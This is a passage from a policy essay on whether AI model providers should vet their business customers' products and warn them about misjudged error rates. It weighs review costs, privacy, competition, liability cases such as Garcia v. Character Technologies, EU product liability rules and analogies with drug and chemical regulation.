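The provider's cost depends mostly on how many products it reviews. Suppose that 100,000 customers each launch one product a year and that 5 percent of the products are high-risk. Spending four hours on each high-risk product would take 20,000 hours, the work of about 11 full-time reviewers. Spending just one hour on every product would take about 56 full-time reviewers. Even at $100 an hour for experts in law or medicine, reviewing only the high-risk products would cost $2 million a year, which is a small expense for a large provider but a large one for a new competitor.

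The burden on developers is also uneven. A bank can easily pay $1,670 for a lawyer's grading, but the two founders of the legal-aid service might not be able to. They may also lack the company website and work history that reviewers find reassuring. OpenAI's old form let people without a company or LinkedIn profile enter "N/A" or "Personal Usage", so individuals didn't fail at the first question, though this may not have helped them later. A provider could reduce the cost by lending applicants graded test sets for common subjects such as housing law or medication. It would need to add new questions regularly, or developers could tune their products to the old ones.

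Developers who dislike the vetting questions can go elsewhere. In PIRG's test, four of the five providers wouldn't have asked any, and anyone can download some models' weights without an interview. Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 high-risk products have a serious fault and that review fixes 70 percent of them. If the developers of 300 faulty products leave for a provider that doesn't ask, review fixes 490 products instead of 700, and the first provider can no longer monitor those developers' products. Careful developers might leave too if filling in the form takes longer than switching providers.

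But developers also have some incentive to do the test, because they can use the results to sell their products. A hospital choosing between two triage assistants would probably prefer the one whose maker can show 300 graded answers and how many planted errors its reviewers caught. Those results would still be useful if the developer later changed provider, although it would have to repeat the test on the new model.

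## Whether providers should be responsible for spotting their customers' mistakes

The EU's AI Act obliges model providers to describe their models' limitations to customers, but not to find out whether a customer has misunderstood them. The argument that they should have to do so rests on five claims:

- A provider can see the same mistake across many customers, while each customer sees only its own product.
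- The provider knows better than its customers how its model fails.
- A warning costs the provider little.
- Many deployers would otherwise learn of the mistake only after it had harmed somebody.
- Whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply should be responsible for preventing it.

If all five are true, providers should look for customers who misjudge the model and warn them.

Deployers often learn of their mistakes too late. Aesthetify heard about its chatbot's false answers from a consumer association, New York City from journalists, and the National Eating Disorders Association from an activist. Mistakes also recur across companies. PIRG found weak safeguards in toys from FoloToy and Alilo, which both named OpenAI as the source of their model.

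In practice, it is less clear that providers know more about their models' errors than their customers do. University researchers measured how often Whisper invented sentences, and Nabla, which built on Whisper, also knew about the fault. A provider can afford more tests than any customer, but so far it has had little reason to test whether its models invent returns policies.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

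The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea of the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Suppose a mistake will cause $100 of harm, and a model provider could prevent it for $5 and a shop for $50. The provider will spend $5 to prevent the mistake if it has to pay for the harm, while the shop will spend $50 if it has to pay instead. If neither has to pay, neither has a reason to act.

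The invented provider in the usage review example had 100,000 customers, of whom 2,000 misjudged the model. If every customer graded 300 answers at $2 each, the tests would cost $60 million. The provider could instead spend $2 million a year on its search and flag 1,685 customers, 1,440 of them correctly. If only the flagged customers each graded 300 answers, they would spend about $1 million, bringing the total to about $3 million.

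That search would still miss 560 mistaken customers. Testing the 98,315 customers who received no warning would cost about $59 million, or $105,000 for each mistaken one. The furniture shop loses more than that in three months by leaving out its check, so the provider's search doesn't excuse developers from testing. Developers also shouldn't treat the lack of a warning as approval, since 0.6 percent of the customers who receive none in this example are mistaken, compared with 2 percent of all customers.

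A provider can also find mistakes at lower cost than its customers only when those mistakes recur. A receptionist at Aesthetify could have found that company's problem by asking its chatbot one question. And a provider that finds a mistake can't fix most of it, because only the customer can hire somebody to read the chatbot's answers.

Developers could pay providers for warnings even if providers had no legal duty to give them, but developers who underestimate their error rates, and so most need warnings, see little reason to buy them. The furniture shop believes that errors are too rare to justify a $2 check, so it would expect almost no benefit from a warning. The customers who receive its false answers have no say in whether it buys one.

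### What the provider doesn't know

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most questions about safety make sense only in a particular context (*AI safety is not a model property*, AI as Normal Technology, 2024). For example, a phishing email is usually an ordinary message, and the harmful part is the page it links to, which the model never sees. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

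The same problem arises with a support bot, where the harm from an invented returns rule depends on the shop's customers, its refund procedure and whether an employee reads the answers first. In the inequality qL < C < pL, a provider can estimate the true error rate, p, by testing, but the developer can judge the cost of an error, L, and of a safeguard, C, much better. The provider should therefore send the developer a measured error rate and let the developer compare the costs. Cutting off a customer would require much better evidence about L.

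Narayanan and Kapoor still want anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Their essay is mainly about misuse and excludes over-reliance on flawed models for legal or medical advice, a problem for which they say studying the models makes sense. An analyst who examines hundreds of requests from one account has far more evidence than a model judging a single request, and that evidence would also help a provider find honest mistakes.

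Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or the setting where people use it. This position is more useful for dealing with developers' misjudgments, because only the provider can train a hosted model to guess less and only the deployer can decide who reads its answers. Either the provider or the developer can test how the model works within the product.

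### Customers who don't want anyone reading their prompts

A system prompt may contain trade secrets, and a request may contain a patient's symptoms. A developer can agree to usage review in its contract, but its end users may never have heard of the model provider.

*Ambriz v. Google* shows the legal risk. Google sells an AI service for call centres to customers including Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot, according to MediaPost's *Google Must Face Privacy Suit Over AI-Powered Assistant*. Callers sued, alleging that Google had secretly transcribed and analysed their conversations in violation of California's wiretap law. In February 2025 a federal judge let the case proceed. The law firm Goodwin (2025) explains that the callers only had to allege that Google was capable of using the calls to improve its models, not that it had done so. In August 2026 the callers were still arguing that Google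 couldn't rely on consent given through its customers' policies, according to MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026).

One answer is to send warnings automatically, without storing the text or showing it to an employee. This keeps staff from reading customers' text, but it doesn't fully answer the callers' complaint in *Ambriz*, because Google's service was software too. A provider would be safer if it could not reuse the text at all, as with OpenAI's alerts for customers with zero data retention. The legal test may also change. *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, a law-journal article, argues that the approach in *Ambriz* is failing.

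Privacy is a stronger objection to searching stored conversations than to testing products with made-up questions.

### Providers that compete with their customers

OpenAI offers ChatGPT Health to people who might otherwise use another company's symptom checker, and Anthropic's Claude Code competes with Cursor. A provider that studies the prompts and failures of a customer it competes with learns how that customer's product works and where it is weak. A provider also has a reason to exaggerate a problem when its warning recommends a more expensive model, because it earns more if the customer switches.

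The provider already processes its customers' text to answer their requests, but a duty to review that text would give employees a legitimate reason to study products that compete with the provider's own. This would make improper use harder to prove. The contract could limit the use of review data to warning customers and keep it from product teams. The provider could also publish its test questions, so that a developer who suspects a warning is a sales pitch can rerun them on a rival's model.

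### Google and Character.AI

American courts don't usually hold a company liable for a finished product just because it supplied a part. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida described two exceptions in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). The supplier is liable if the part itself was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in building the part into the product, and this made the product defective and caused the harm.

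Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. She sued the app's maker, its two founders, and Google, where the founders had previously worked. In May 2025 the court let most of her claims proceed, including those against Google. At that stage it had to treat her allegations as true, so it made no findings about what Google had done.

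Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that Google had contributed technology and the computing power the app could not exist without. If Character.AI had used only technology resembling what Google had published, the component claim would have failed. The court also contrasted Google with a company that had designed car seats with a carmaker. Another court had found that this was not substantial participation. Google denied creating any part of the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

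A provider that only sells access to a general-purpose model is less involved in the product than Google allegedly was. It probably wouldn't be liable for a customer's support bot unless the model itself was defective. Sending the customer test results should not change that, but rewriting the customer's system prompt might look more like participation in building the bot.

The court also allowed a claim that Google had aided Character.AI's wrongdoing, and its reasons could discourage providers from vetting customers. It noted that Google's services were available only to sophisticated companies and tailored to Character.AI's needs. The US Supreme Court had earlier rejected a similar claim against Twitter, whose services were open to everyone. By that reasoning, a provider that sells the same access to anyone faces less legal risk than one that gets to know its customers.

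The case did not resolve these questions because the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). The terms were not disclosed in the court documents, and the companies also agreed to settle suits in Colorado, New York and Texas (Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026)). In October, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy (Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026)). When an application developer can't pay, an injured person has a strong reason to sue its suppliers.

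### Whether it pays not to know

The claim that Google aided Character.AI required actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, not just carelessness in failing to know about it. Garcia's evidence included internal Google reports about the dangers of its models, and the court cited an earlier case in which a bank's investigation helped show that it knew about a fraud. If a provider listed the customers who misjudge its model and then did nothing, the list would be the same kind of evidence.

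Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar incentive in companies' tests for misuse. A company that discovers a danger it can't remove must admit that it is releasing a dangerous model, so it is better off not finding out.

Not knowing protects a provider only partly, because negligence also covers what a company should have known. In one lawsuit over a user's suicide, the plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had both actual knowledge and constructive knowledge (what it should have known), and pointed to the data it had gathered about the user, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). A California suit described in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* claims that OpenAI knew a user was dangerous. So a provider that stores the text but never examines it may still have to explain why.

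Looking for customers' mistakes can prevent harm without saving the provider any money. As an invented example, suppose that 100 mistaken customers would each seriously harm somebody, and that a provider that never looked would have a 2 percent chance of having to pay for each harm. It would expect to pay for two. Now suppose that it looks and sends warnings, which prevent 60 of the harms, but that knowing about the mistakes raises its chance of paying for each of the other 40 to 5 percent. It would still expect to pay for two.

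Lawmakers could change this by ensuring that a provider that promptly warns a customer is no more liable than one that never looked. In the example, the provider that warns would then expect to pay for 0.8 harms instead of two. American federal courts already follow a related rule. If a company makes its product safer after an accident, the injured person generally can't use the change to prove negligence. Warnings would have to include specific test results to qualify for the protection, because otherwise providers would email every customer a generic warning that AI makes mistakes.

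Most of the 2026 lawsuits don't test whether a provider is responsible for its customers' mistakes, because they concern ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells directly to users. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 complaints filed on 13 and 14 October, eight by state attorneys general. The states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety and reliability, and cite insiders' warnings as evidence that it should have known better. According to the Daily Journal, a business owner is suing over faulty confidentiality agreements, alleging that OpenAI failed to warn users that ChatGPT's advice is unreliable. In another case, someone used ChatGPT to try to escape a legal settlement, and the other party sued OpenAI (Barnes & Thornburg, *Lawsuit Alleges AI Chatbot Engages in Unauthorized Practice of Law*, 2026). *Ambriz* does concern customers' products,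 but it is a privacy case.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product, whether customers download it or use it over the internet. Manufacturers are liable for defects even if nobody proves they were at fault. If a manufacturer builds a defective component into a product and it makes the product defective, the component's maker is liable too, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A language model inside a medical scribe app would probably count as a component. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law (EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*).

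This removes much of the incentive to avoid looking for problems, because a claimant doesn't have to prove what the company knew. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a model provider can't escape liability by listing every possible error. A manufacturer also keeps control of its software after sale if it can still update it, which is true of a hosted model but not of downloaded weights.

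The directive covers death, injury, medically certified psychological harm, damage to private property and lost personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses.

| Harm | Could the new rules apply? |
|---|---|
| The furniture shop's assistant invents a refund rule | No, the customer loses only money |
| A patient picks a surgeon because a chatbot invented a qualification | Not for the fee; perhaps if the operation injures the patient |
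| An invented sentence in a medical record leads to the wrong treatment | Yes, if it injures the patient |
| A chatbot for people with eating disorders recommends a calorie deficit | Yes, if a user becomes ill |
| A lawyer files an invented case and the client loses | No, unless the client suffers more than a financial loss |

Even in the cases marked "yes", lawyers could argue about whether anything was defective. Information is not a product under the directive, so a company might claim that a false sentence is information. The patient's lawyer would reply that the defect is in the software that produced the sentence.

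Sellers of AI agents also benefit from the gap for financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and that the directive won't change this. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who favours new rules. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Parliament's centrist parties disagree about whether to bring such rules back.

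### Drug makers and chemical suppliers

American drug makers can usually meet their duty to warn patients by informing the prescribing doctor, who knows the patient. They must also report serious unexpected side effects to the regulator within 15 days. A doctor may dismiss a single strange reaction when the manufacturer has heard of 40 like it. Model providers may similarly be able to see that many customers are making the same mistake, when each customer sees only their own case.

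The comparison with drugs is weaker on the customer's side. Doctors train for years and can lose their licence, while anybody can become an application developer in 15 minutes. A pill also has the same contents for every patient, but a developer's system prompt and documents change how a model behaves. A single warning to all customers is therefore less useful for models than for drugs, and the case for checking individual products is stronger.

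The EU's REACH rules on chemicals address uses that suppliers don't know about. Suppliers of hazardous substances must give business customers a safety data sheet, which for many substances covers particular uses. A customer with another use can tell the supplier and ask for an assessment, or assess the use itself if it wants to keep its process secret. The customer must also tell the supplier about anything that casts doubt on the recommended precautions. A similar system for language models would let developers either disclose their use to the provider or run the tests themselves, but would require them to report recurring errors in both cases.

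Chemical suppliers have an easier task than model providers, because a solvent is equally flammable in every factory, whereas a model's error rate varies from product to product. But a provider can correct a hosted model for all its customers at once, while a supplier can't change solvent it has already delivered.

### Facts and costs

Providers could resolve some of these disagreements by collecting data. A provider could test a random sample of customers' products to estimate how many developers misjudge the model. It could also warn a random half of the developers it flags and later compare their safeguards with those of the rest. If warnings rarely changed anything, there would be little reason to require them. Letting customers turn off automatic checks would show how many object to them.

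Better data wouldn't settle who should pay. If all 100,000 customers split the $2 million search cost, each would pay $20 a year, so careful developers would be paying to protect other companies' users. If only the 1,440 mistaken developers paid, each would owe about $1,400 and have a reason to hide its mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of the costs of harmful uses, because they profit from the beneficial ones, but that no legal tool exists to enforce it.

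People who agree on all the figures can still disagree about privacy. Someone may accept that searching patients' messages without their consent would prevent injuries and still believe that nobody should do it. People can also disagree about who should be liable when a developer goes bankrupt, because either the injured person bears the loss or a supplier pays for a mistake that it may have had no way of seeing.
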